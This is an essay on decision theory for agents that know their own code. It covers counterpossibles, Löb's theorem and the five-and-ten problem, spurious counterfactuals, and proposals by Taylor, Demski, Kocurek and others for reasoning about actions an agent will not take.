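Williamson's best evidence comes from mathematics. To show that there is no largest prime, suppose that p were the largest, and let p! be the product of all the whole numbers up to p. Then p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. The proof needs both counterpossibles to be true, although their conclusions contradict each other. Bringing in impossible worlds where the consequences of a supposition don't all hold can make some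 counterpossibles false, but these may include the ones a mathematician has to assert.

The best-known evidence on the other side is an example Williamson adapts from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Thomas Hobbes believed he could square the circle, which is impossible. The claim that sick children in the South American mountains would have cared if he had secretly succeeded seems plainly false. Williamson explains this as a mistake that comes from a useful habit. We imagine Hobbes doing geometry in his room, judge that the children would not have cared, and reject the conditional that says they would. The impossibility plays no part in this judgement. The habit works well for ordinary suppositions, but it would also lead us to reject "If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite", because its main clause is absurd. On reflection we accept that conditional, so the habit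 cannot be fully reliable.

Vacuists also deny that their view makes counterpossibles pointless. Someone who wonders whether Plato was Socrates can learn something from hearing that, if he had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. Williamson compares counterpossibles to "Every unicorn is a fish", which logicians count as true because no unicorn is a counterexample, but which isn't thereby worth saying in a conversation about fish.

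### What vacuity does to a choice

Vacuism makes counterpossibles useless to a robot that chooses by consulting them. It would be true that if the robot's program returned "shortcut", it would score 2, but also that it would score 1,000 and that it would score −1,000. Schwarz draws this conclusion in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. If counterpossibles behave as they do in mathematical proofs, then supposing that FDT recommended taking both boxes implies that the closed box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square. Williamson's defence of the usefulness of counterpossibles doesn't help the robot, because the person in his example who learned something about Plato didn't know that the supposition was impossible, whereas the robot does.

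Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer. They treat an agent's hypotheticals as tools, like notes on scratch paper, rather than as claims about possible worlds, so Williamson's arguments about the meaning of "if" don't apply directly. But the agent still needs a rule for what to include in a hypothetical, and ordinary deduction is a bad rule for this.

Soares and Fallenstein show this with a procedure that chooses by searching for proofs. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, it looks for an option that provably leads to that outcome, and it recommends the first one it finds. Take a game in which High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, and a program that always returns Low. One can easily prove that this program does not return Medium, and therefore, by explosion, that if it returned Medium, it would receive 3. If the procedure tries Medium before High, it recommends Medium. Soares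 and Fallenstein also wonder whether it means anything to ask what such a program would get if it "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

### The five-and-ten problem

In that example, an outside procedure gives bad advice about a program too simple to reason. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent misleads itself. Demski and Garrabrant present it with two short programs. The universe, U, pays out whatever the agent takes, which is $5 if it takes the five-dollar bill and $10 if it takes the ten. The agent, A, knows both programs, its own included. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

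(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

This looks like a sensible design. Taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays 10, so one would expect the agent to find no proof that the five is better. But consider the sentence P:

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

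The arrow here stands for the "if" of formal logic, which makes a conditional false only when its first part is true and its second part false.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent, given enough time, finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
3. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so "A = 10" is false, and the second half of P is true as well.
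5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

So far, this shows only that P would be true if it were provable. Löb's theorem supplies the rest. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. With □ standing for "it is provable that", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

The agent's system can carry out steps 1 to 5, which only require it to follow two short programs, so it can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

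Löb's theorem is surprising, because one might expect every system to be able to prove that whatever it proves is true. The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S is provable, the system can prove this conditional. It can also prove that S is provable, so it can prove P. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P. Together with the assumption □P → P, that gives □S → P. This is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and so it can prove P.

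Nothing in the five-and-ten argument is false. The agent has correctly proved that taking the ten leads to $0, but in a sense of "leads to" that makes any claim about the result of an untaken action true. Demski and Garrabrant call such a result a *spurious counterfactual*. The agent cannot correct it by thinking longer, and because it never takes the ten, it never sees that doing so would have yielded $10.

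Löb's theorem can also have good effects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2014 paper on programs that read each other's code, describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots with enough time to search for proofs always cooperate, again because a proof that they will cooperate would lead them to do so. However, each FairBot needs to know only what the other will actually do, whereas the five-and-ten agent needs to know what would follow from an action it will not take.

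### Repairs and their costs

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the five only when it finds a proof and takes the ten by default. Suppose the agent instead checks the shortest proofs first and acts on the first one that shows what both actions lead to. It then takes the ten, because the legitimate proof is very short. But spurious proofs are short too, and they get barely any longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If someone replaces the universe with a complicated program that pays out the same amounts, a spurious proof can become the shortest.

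Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. If the agent slightly doubts its hardware, it can calculate probabilities for actions it would otherwise be certain not to take, but the results may be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would then be malfunctioning. If it goes left because of that expectation, its reasoning has failed.

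A more radical remedy is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three conditions that yield Löb's theorem when sentences can refer to themselves. Whenever the system proves a sentence, it can also prove that the sentence is provable; it can prove this fact about itself; and when a conditional and its "if" clause are both provable, so is the "then" clause. Standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions, with "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" in place of "it is provable that", and the theorem makes them inconsistent. For example, a standard logic of knowledge includes the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. It therefore contains "if the agent knows that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", from which Löb's theorem yields 0 = 1. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this, but adopting them would mean giving up the logics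 that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on. A consistent logic also isn't enough for the agent to work out what would happen if it took the ten.

#### Refusing to act as proved

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a simpler trap. If an agent always does what it has proved it will do, then a proof that it will take a given action would make it take that action, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. An adversary could present the proof, or the agent could find it on its own. To be safe, the agent must be willing to defy any proof about what it will do. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent would take the ten if it proved that it would take the five.

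A consistent agent with this rule never has to use it. If the agent could prove that it would take the five, it would take the ten, and its system would have proved something false. The rule also blocks the argument above at step 2. To show that finding a proof of P leads the agent to take the five, the system would have to prove that the rule won't apply. It would then have to prove that some sentence is unprovable, which would imply its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof for systems of this kind.

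Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching procedure is protected in the same way when it evaluates its own options. If it proved that it would not choose some option, it could also prove that the option led to the best outcome, and would then choose it. So no such proof exists, and it picks the best option for which it can prove an outcome.

This protection has several drawbacks. In its ideal form, the procedure requires knowing whether a proof exists anywhere in an infinite search, which no computer can always determine. It is of little use where outcomes are random and nothing relevant is provable. An agent using it can also lose to weaker opponents. In one game, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives that amount in dollars if the numbers add up to no more than 10. A human who has heard that the agent is a superb predictor writes 9. The agent predicts this and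 writes 1. Agents that have the rule fail in another way in the Troll Bridge problem, discussed below with logical uncertainty.

This rule has a further drawback for an agent that has to report on its own conduct. A robot with this rule cannot prove in advance that it will take the path, because if it proved this, it would do something else. An engineer who assumes the robot's logic is consistent may be able to prove it, but the robot can only find out by choosing.

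#### Exploring at random

Demski and Garrabrant also consider *epsilon-exploration*, where the agent takes each action with some small probability. It sometimes takes the ten and learns that doing so yields $10. The method works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

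Even then, the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An occasional random theft may do the applicant little harm, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a one-off anomaly is worth punishing. But an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job. Experience of random thefts would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

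Exploration is also a poor way to learn about other goals. If the delivery robot takes the shortcut at random, it learns what happens to the flowers, but not whether a robot without the penalty would have chosen the shortcut.

#### Pointing to oneself

Another repair gives the agent an explicit pointer to itself and treats the universe as a function that takes an agent as input. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent builds a substitute that returns "ten" in this situation but otherwise behaves exactly as the agent does, then calculates how much the substitute would receive. It does the same for the $5. The substitutes' choices are fixed, so proofs about them never depend on what the original agent will do. The agent finds that the substitutes would receive $10 and $5, so it takes the $10.

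This amounts to the intervention that CDT makes on the node for an act, and it has the same limits. The substitute replaces the agent only where someone has marked the agent's place. If a predictor has a private copy of the original program, that copy will keep returning its original output. Other programs may also treat the substitute differently from the agent it replaces. For example, a program that cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on its own would defect against a substitute that always cooperates.

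Demski and Garrabrant explain that the five-and-ten problem looks easy to readers because they have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes. Making that division is most of the work of solving the problem. A self-pointer gives the agent this division from the start. The agent can also use it to answer a question about goals, by putting a program that maximises R into the hole. That program is again A(R), and the supposition is no longer impossible.

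### Making some counterpossibles false

When the whole program stays fixed, the question has an answer only if some counterpossibles are true and others false. Philosophers have proposed several accounts that allow this.

In 1997, Nolan extended Lewis's method by adding impossible worlds to the ranking. In the closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle, the sick children are just as ill and don't know what he has done, so it is false that they would have cared. To stop the new worlds from affecting ordinary counterfactuals, Nolan suggested the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which ranks every possible world as closer than any impossible one. In *On the Substitution of Identicals in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Kocurek puts it roughly as the rule that if something possible had happened, nothing impossible would have.

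Nolan's condition matters for agents that know their own code. The robot could have had different code, so there are possible worlds where its algorithm, whatever it is there, returns "shortcut". Under Nolan's condition, the robot must consider those worlds before any impossible ones. An agent that satisfies Counterfactual Robustness is certain that it would still run the same function, so it skips those worlds and considers impossible worlds where that function returns something else. Kocurek notes that this violates Nolan's condition. Adding impossible worlds therefore does not by itself favour the reading that FDT's supporters want.

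Williamson doubts that anyone can rank impossible worlds sensibly. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed ranking them partly by how many of their sentences conflict with the relevant background facts, but it is hard to see how to compare two worlds that each contain infinitely many sentences. Williamson also objects that the truth of a counterfactual would depend on which of a thing's names it uses. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. "If Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would not be Phosphorus" is trivially true. Replacing the second "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" gives "If Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not be Phosphorus", which Nolan's allies want to call false. Yet if a rocket would have hit Hesperus, it surely would have hit Phosphorus. Many of these allies reply that the choice of name matters only when the "if" clause is impossible. Kocurek argues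 that this restriction is untenable, and that anyone who rejects vacuism should accept that the truth of all counterfactuals depends partly on how we represent things, as the truth of reports of people's beliefs does.

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, takes an example from computer science that doesn't rest on intuitions about Hobbes. No algorithm can decide, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether it is logically valid. Nor can any algorithm decide whether an arbitrary computer program will eventually stop, or whether an arbitrary statement of arithmetic is true. Jenny argues that these limits hold in every possible world. Computer scientists nevertheless distinguish between two counterpossibles:

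- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too.
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too.

It is true that if an algorithm could decide logical validity, one could also solve the halting problem, but false that one could also decide every statement of arithmetic. To show this, researchers imagine an ordinary computer connected to an "oracle" that correctly answers any question about validity. They can prove that such a machine could do the first but not the second. If vacuism were correct, and every counterfactual with an impossible supposition were true, solving any undecidable problem would count as a way of solving every other, and the theory of which problems reduce to which would have no distinctions left to describe. Jenny thinks philosophers should not dismiss an established science on such grounds. A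 vacuist can answer that the theorems about oracle machines contain no counterfactuals and would still hold. Jenny replies that the theorems matter because of the counterfactual relation they are meant to capture.

Whoever is right about the meaning of "if", the example should encourage someone designing an agent, because it shows that an impossible supposition can have definite, provable consequences. It has them because the theory specifies exactly where the oracle enters the computation and leaves the rest of the machine unchanged, much as the self-pointer did. The example gives less guidance about cases where nobody has specified where the supposition enters.

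A third approach uses causal models with nodes for mathematical facts, as FDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares's standard example is 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Suppose two calculators compute this sum, and a scribe in Paris writes down what one of them displays. If the node for the sum is set to 7337, both displays and the scribe's note change, but the colour of the calculators does not. The node for 6288 + 1049 also keeps its true value of 7337, unless the graph has an arrow leading to it. The false supposition does not imply everything, because its effects travel only along arrows. The result therefore depends on whether the arrows have been drawn correctly.

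Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak avoid impossible worlds by changing what words mean. For example, intuitionists, who accept a mathematical claim only when there is a construction that proves it, use "not" and "or" differently from classical logicians. To evaluate the conditional "If intuitionistic logic were correct, every statement would still be either true or false," one reads these words as an intuitionist would and checks whether its second half still holds in general. It doesn't, so the conditional is false, and no impossible world is needed to show this. Kocurek reports that for simple languages this method yields the same logic as impossible worlds do. For the robot, it would mean letting the name of its program stand for a different function that returns "shortcut" here. The supposition then resembles the *de dicto* reading, and someone still has to choose the function.

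### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

An agent choosing under uncertainty needs more than true and false counterpossibles. For each option, it has to assign probabilities to outcomes on the supposition that its function returned that option. Schwarz argues that the numbers it gets will not be probabilities. When the agent supposes that its function returned "shortcut", it presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because it can't calculate anything if it begins to doubt that 0 and 1 are different. But those axioms imply that the function returns "path". The agent then gives probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something they imply, which the rules of probability forbid.

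The most extreme case, which Kocurek sets out, is the supposition that A and not-A are both true. Each should then have probability 1, but the axioms of probability require the probability of not-A to be 1 minus the probability of A, which is 0. Williamson has the same worry, and thinks it would be foolish to give up the axioms to save a theory of counterpossibles, since the axioms' usefulness depends on their mathematical strength.

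Kocurek replies that the objection confuses two meanings of "not". One is the agent's own, which may obey unusual rules under a strange supposition. The other is the one the theorist uses to describe the agent and state the axioms. Let ¬A be the agent's sentence "not A", and let −A be the set of cases where A doesn't hold. On the contradictory supposition, A and ¬A can both have probability 1, because both sentences hold in the cases the agent is imagining. But A and −A can't both hold in any case, so the probability that both hold is 0. The axioms apply to −A, so the supposition doesn't violate them.

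This seems to me a good reply to the formal complaint, although it doesn't give an agent everything it needs. The robot can imagine cases where the axioms of arithmetic hold, its function returns "shortcut", and the inference connecting the two fails. It can assign these cases probabilities that add up to 1 and calculate an expected utility. But it still has to decide which inferences fail, and the distinction between two kinds of "not" doesn't determine which ones.

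Part of Schwarz's objection, which does not depend on the meaning of "not", also still stands. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's applies to FDT. The theorem derives the maximisation of expected utility from more basic rules about preference. According to Schwarz, it requires that an act be certain on the supposition used to evaluate it. But if FDT recommended refusing to pay blackmailers, those who foresaw this would probably leave the agent alone, and the agent would have no demand to refuse. So the supposition that FDT recommends refusing may make an actual refusal unlikely.

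### Learning what depends on what

Investigators have established methods for discovering causes. To find out whether a switch controls a lamp, they can flip the switch, and they can often learn a lot just by watching. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no comparable method exists for discovering how one fact logically depends on another, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

Soares and Fallenstein show that the difficulties accumulate quickly. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself should suppose that both change together. But the copy may be written in a different programming language, or disguised so that its code looks nothing like the original. An opponent may do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, in which case the graph needs a node for chance as well as one for the agent's program. Other opponents may act on a rough model of the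 agent that doesn't include its code.

An agent using FDT that supposes a different output for one problem must also decide whether to hold its outputs for other problems fixed, a question Schwarz raises. For example, when the robot supposes that its program returned "shortcut" in this garden, it must decide whether the program still returns "path" in the garden next door. If that output changes too, the robot might choose a route in this garden because of the route's advantages next door.

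Kocurek doubts that a single ranking of worlds or a single graph will suit every case. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which rankings or graphs give them the most utility in typical situations. This could work where agents meet similar situations many times and try different actions. It is less promising for an agent like the one that always takes the five, because its bad assumption about the ten keeps it from gathering evidence against that assumption. Kocurek accepts that the problem remains, since which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on context.

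Suppose an operator's phone displays a forecast of the robot's route. Supposing that the robot's program returned "shortcut" should change the forecast if the phone runs a copy of that program, but not if the phone just repeats last week's route. The robot could distinguish these cases by inspecting the phone. But the phone may instead run a program that another company wrote independently, and whose forecasts have matched the robot's route in every garden so far. Testing more gardens would show whether the match continues, but not whether the forecast for this garden would change if the robot's program returned "shortcut" here, because nobody can make the robot's program return anything but "path" and then look at the phone.

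## The view that there is no such fact, or that it concerns a different agent

If no one can make the robot's program return "shortcut", perhaps there is no fact about what would happen if it did. The decision theorist Jessica Taylor has defended this view. She has also defended an alternative, that supposing the program returns "shortcut" means supposing a robot with different code.

Taylor imagines an agent that learns it is a robot with source code A. It can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed before choosing, and A returns X. But the robot remembers believing that it could have taken Y. To keep that belief, it seems to need a world where A returns Y, which decision theorists call a *logical counterfactual*. Taylor doubts that anyone could produce a good theory of such worlds, because anyone who reasons about one for long enough will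 calculate that A returns X, contradicting the supposition that it returns Y.

### Conditionals that expire

*Counterfactual nonrealism* is the view that there are only the actions an agent takes and the observations it gets, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Before it chooses, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can still work out what is certain to follow if it takes the path and if it takes the shortcut. It then picks the action with the best guaranteed result. This is the "if" of formal logic, which the five-and-ten agent also used.

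These conditionals are useful only until the robot proves that it will take the path. After that, every conditional that begins "If I take the shortcut" is trivially true, so if someone later asks the robot whether the shortcut would have been better, it can't give an informative answer.

Taylor's main complaint about this view is that it makes judgements relative to what the judge knows. An engineer with a faster computer can work out the robot's choice while the robot is still deciding. The engineer's conditionals about the shortcut are then vacuous, while the robot's are not, so the two can't agree on whether the robot is choosing well. The engineer's extra knowledge is what made the conditionals vacuous, so deferring to the better-informed judge would mean deferring to the one who can say less about the option the robot rejects.

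A nonrealist agent can also be misled by spurious counterfactuals. Taylor accepts that such an agent would probably need the rule of acting against any proof about its own choice, which fails in the Troll Bridge problem.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks formal logic's "if" is the wrong tool even for a nonrealist, and gives the *happy dance problem* as a reason. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of receiving a bonus and thinks there is a 20% chance that it would dance if it did. It evaluates the plan "if I get the bonus, I dance" by supposing that this conditional is true. The conditional is true in the 50% of cases without a bonus and in the 10% with a bonus and a dance, so the probability of a bonus falls from 1/2 to 10/60, or 1/6. The same calculation for the plan not to dance gives 40/90, or 4/9. Planning to dance therefore seems to make the bonus less likely.

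Taylor replies that the agent should decide about dancing after it learns about the bonus, because the problem then disappears. Demski agrees that this works, but it doesn't help an agent that has to settle its whole policy in advance. He would rather use conditional beliefs, which belong with the treatment of logical uncertainty.

The two also disagree about what a nonrealist may believe about programs. Demski holds that a real counterfactual can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. "A(tails) = pay" meets this test, but "If the coin lands tails, I pay", interpreted as in formal logic, does not, because it is automatically true when the coin lands heads. Demski concludes that anyone who treats an agent as a function from observations to actions has accepted facts about what it would do in situations it never meets. Taylor replies that what a program returns for a given input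 is an ordinary logical fact, and that nonrealism rejects only worlds where such facts are false.

If Taylor is right, a nonrealist can accept that A(R) is "shortcut", and a robot whose goal is an input can still work out what it would do under a different goal. A robot that counts the penalty as part of its code gets no answer. Nonrealists still need to explain how this second robot could review its decisions after making them, because an agent that can't compare what it did with what it might have done will find it hard to learn from a mistake.

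### Other conduct, other code

Taylor came to prefer a view called *policy-dependent source code*, which starts from the fact that each program has only one policy, though many programs can share the same one. If the robot had read that its code was A and then taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different too, say B. And if its code had been B, it would not have read that its code was A.

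On this view, the robot was wrong to look for a world where A returns Y. It kept fixed what it had read about itself while changing what it did, and the two can't vary separately. The world it was looking for is one where a robot with code B takes Y, which involves no contradiction.

This resembles Kocurek's *de dicto* reading of "my algorithm". Taylor adds that the robot's evidence about itself must change along with the function. Models of agents commonly assume that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it has done so far. That assumption fails here, because what the robot reads about its code in the morning depends on what its policy would have it do in the afternoon. Taylor acknowledges that this makes the analysis harder.

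In return, proofs about its own choice can no longer mislead the robot. A proof that A returns "path" implies nothing about a world where the robot's code isn't A, so it can't make the shortcut look disastrous, and the robot doesn't need a rule about defying proofs. Taylor also thinks the view removes the relativism, since the engineer and the robot can both consider the world with code B, whatever they know about A.

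Taylor concedes that the view doesn't determine which program B is, though in most decision problems it makes no difference. One suggestion is a program identical to A except for an added line that makes it return "shortcut" in this situation. Taylor accepts that this version changes the code least, but warns that other agents could punish a program for containing such a crude exception. A robot with no penalty, or with a smaller λ, would also fit the supposition.

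### Goals read off from conduct

The choice of B matters more when the question is about goals. Taylor's account of goals starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of utility, in which a utility function summarises a coherent pattern of choices. On this view, an agent's utility function is a rationalisation of its policy. We infer it from what the agent does, and it can't conflict with that behaviour.

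An agent that is still deciding doesn't yet have a complete policy from which to infer its goal, so it works from an idea of its goal. Taylor therefore distinguishes this idea, U, from the utility function that the agent's behaviour will turn out to fit. The two usually match, but an agent can use U to evaluate a policy that does not maximise U. If it adopted that policy, U would not have been its real goal.

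Taylor's distinction gives the robot three ways to understand the supposition that it takes the shortcut:

- The shortcut maximises U after all.
- The robot is maximising something other than U.
- The robot isn't maximising anything.

A logical counterfactual requires the shortcut to maximise U, which is impossible with scores of 2 and 6. Taylor considers this counterfactual the strangest of the three. We can easily imagine that the robot has a smaller λ than it thought, or that a steering fault sends it over the flowers. So when the robot supposes that it takes the shortcut, it should suppose that it is not a U-maximiser. The supposition then has a consistent meaning, and the robot can still use U to judge the result, as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues used their present goal to judge a successor that didn't share it.

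This is a good account of a question about an action, but it is less helpful when the robot starts with the goal and asks what it would do if it were an R-maximiser. If goals are defined by behaviour, "I would take the shortcut" is true by definition, because a robot that took the path would not count as an R-maximiser. The earlier robot that only looks at paved routes takes the path even when given R. An engineer would say that it pursues R badly, but on Taylor's definition R isn't its goal.

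The definition also needs a restriction on what can count as a goal. Without one, every policy is optimal for some goal, so even a robot with faulty steering is maximising a goal, and Taylor's last two possibilities become the same. Three robots that always take the path would also have the same goal, even though only one contains a penalty. An engineer who wants to know what deleting the penalty would do has to treat the goal as what is written in the code, because that is what the engineer can delete.

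### Demski's strange worlds

Demski was unsympathetic to policy-dependent source code at first. He asked why a world with different code is better than a world with the same code and a different result, since the contradiction may only move back a step. If the programmers wrote A, a world where the robot runs B contradicts the facts about what they wrote. Taylor answered that in that world they would have written B, because something in the process leading up to it was different. These differences trace back to different random events, different initial conditions, different laws of physics, or a different place for the agent in the world, none of which is a logical contradiction.

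Philosophers face a similar choice about ordinary actions in a deterministic universe. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains that two claims seem true: if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated, and the universe would not have begun differently. Under determinism, the two seem unable to both be true, and many philosophers think that giving up either causes problems for causal decision theory. Gallow argued in 2023 that both can be kept, but the article does not accept this argument. Taylor is willing to let the past change, so the robot's supposition includes some changes to history. How much of history it should change is a separate dispute.

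Demski also asked how much the agent is supposed to know about logic. If it hasn't worked out what programs do, there is no reason to trust its beliefs about which code produces which behavior. If it has, Demski expects the familiar problems with proofs to return. Taylor wants an agent that uses all the logic it can but chooses its policy as if it hadn't yet observed anything. Taylor says that whether this agent would explore enough depends on how good its model of the world is, and that learning a good model is a problem for every approach.

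His more serious objection is that consistent worlds can mislead an agent about what to do. The most likely world where the robot takes the shortcut may differ from ours in ways that have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose manufacturers mostly build flower-trampling robots in worlds where flower beds are tough, so trampling does 2 points of damage instead of 8. In those worlds, the shortcut scores 10 − 2 = 8, which beats the 6 for the path. The robot therefore takes the shortcut in its own garden, where the flowers are delicate, and scores 2.

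Demski develops the point with a repeated five-and-ten problem. On every turn, going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. The agent has plenty of experience with these payoffs and should go left every time. To evaluate going right, it imagines versions of itself with a hard-coded exception. Version N goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on no more than 1/N of them.

Demski supposes that the worlds that produce such oddities vary widely in how good they are, and that one in ten is far better than anything the agent could achieve in reality. If the agent considers one version after another, it can expect to find one in such a world by about N = 10. After ten turns to the left, that version's exception applies. Going left again would show that the agent isn't that version, while going right leaves open the possibility that it is. So it goes right until right turns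 make up more than a tenth of the total. Then it goes left until the share has fallen to a tenth, when the exception applies again. It never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time, and earns about $9.50 a turn instead of $10.

The first $5 payment need not teach the agent that it isn't in the wonderful world. The version of the agent in that world may also get $5 for going right and be rich for other reasons. Demski admits to being imprecise about how such an agent would reason, and Taylor has not specified a decision procedure that would settle the question.

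Taylor agrees that worlds with faulty or unusual agents may be strange, but expects them to be less strange than a world where a known U-maximiser fails to maximise U. Taylor also compares the case to the *smoking lesion* problem, in which a genetic condition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what the act would be evidence for, and on the usual account it advises against smoking, although abstaining can't change anyone's genes. Taylor says that policy-dependent source code has much in common with EDT, because both treat the sort of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy.

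In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes separates counterfactuals that help people work out what they control from those that help them reason about evidence, and blames the difficulties of accounts like Lewis's on using one relation for both. Demski's agent makes this mistake when it treats going right, which would only be evidence of a wonderful world, as a way to produce one. By the end of the exchange, Demski found Taylor's idea more plausible, but still expected it to fail in this way. Taylor's view needs a rule for choosing B that excludes irrelevant good fortune, and Taylor doesn't claim to have one.

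An operator who only wants to know what the robot would do without its penalty can avoid much of this trouble by specifying what the garden is like, including the flowers. The robot then has no reason to infer from its imagined behavior that the flowers are tough.

### Correspondences that someone can build

A more recent proposal, pragmatic FDT or p-FDT, is meant to keep functional decision theory's cooperation with copies while ignoring counterpossibles. It is a response to an objection by the philosopher Will MacAskill, who describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. MacAskill argues that whether the two run the same algorithm depends on how one interprets the minus sign, so there is no fact about whether they do. FDT needs such facts to determine which other processes count as copies of the agent.

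On p-FDT, two functions f and g are equivalent if someone can build a correspondence between them. This is a relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that φ covers. For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and flips the sign of the outputs. The correspondence can be partial, so two negotiators might match only in how they respond to a low offer. The agent then decides in four steps.

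1. It works out what CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from it.
2. It looks for likely correspondences between its own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each one, it finds the best way to decide if the corresponding process decides likewise, allowing for the chance that the correspondence isn't real.
4. It acts on the best of these if that beats CDT's recommendation. Otherwise, it does what CDT recommends.

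In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor may be running a simulation of the agent. If the probability of this is q, and the agent expects the closed box to be empty if there is no simulation, then taking both boxes is worth $1,000 and taking only the closed box is worth q × $1,000,000. The agent therefore takes one box if q is above 0.1%. But if the predictor only checks for a gene that goes with taking both boxes 99.9% of the time, the agent takes both. To establish a correspondence between the gene and its decision, the agent would have to see the gene change with the decision.

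p-FDT is meant for cases like the operator's phone, which runs an independently written forecasting program. Unlike FDT, it supplies a usable procedure for them. The robot can give both programs a wide range of gardens and try hard to make them disagree. If they never do, it provisionally treats them as equivalent over that range.

Testing has to cover many gardens because relabelling is permissive. In the original garden alone, a robot with goal U corresponds to one with goal R if φ relabels "path" as "shortcut". The correspondence fails in a garden without flowers, where both robots take the shortcut.

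The proposal still relies on some impossible suppositions. When the agent considers a decision it won't make, it supposes that its own function, and now every corresponding function too, returned something else. The defence of p-FDT is that its fixed rules stop the agent from reasoning far enough to reach a contradiction. This defence comes with the concession that a predictor could exploit the limit, for example by rewarding the agent for choosing its second-best option. Another concession is that agents with different abilities to find correspondences will legitimately decide differently, which brings back some of the relativism that bothered Taylor. p-FDT also needs an explanation of why years of matching forecasts count as a correspondence when a 99.9% match with a gene does not. The explanation given is that the gene wouldn't change with the decision, but that is itself a counterfactual.

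### Counterfactuals from the inside

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Leong argues that something like this will happen to every account. He asks why agents don't use crazy counterfactuals, such as expecting the world to explode if they publish an essay. The obvious answer, that such agents would do badly, already relies on counterfactuals, because one has to imagine agents with different counterfactuals in various possible situations and compare the results. The comparison also depends on which situations one counts as possible.

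Suppose an agent counts a set of worlds W as possible and bases its decisions on W. It also uses W to evaluate other agents, so it finds that those who decide as it does decide best. An agent that starts from a different set will usually approve of itself in the same way. Leong concludes that counterfactuals make sense only from within counterfactual reasoning. He doesn't regard this circularity as a disaster, since the alternative may be to stop at a point where no justification is possible, and experience can still revise the agent's starting point. But he admits he has almost no idea how to handle circular justification in general.

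*Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* (2022), which won a prize Leong offered for work on the subject, tries to reduce the circularity. It treats causes as real and counterfactuals as altered models of them that people construct because they are useful. Suppose someone is choosing a program to install in a machine, and the program can affect the world only through its outputs. If two programs behave identically except that one follows CDT in more of its decisions, that one will do better in expectation. So anyone who accepts one counterfactual, about which program to install, has reason to want a program that uses many more.

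The argument assumes unlimited computing power, a choice based only on consequences, and a machine whose code nobody else can read or use to predict its behavior, all of which the essay calls unrealistic. The argument also starts with a counterfactual, so the essay looks to evolution for a starting point that needs none. Evolution produces many creatures with slightly different genes, and some have more descendants, so nobody has to imagine what a creature with other genes would do. The essay says that creatures that reason causally became common because they reproduced more, but concedes that the circularity may return once one explains their success by their reasoning.

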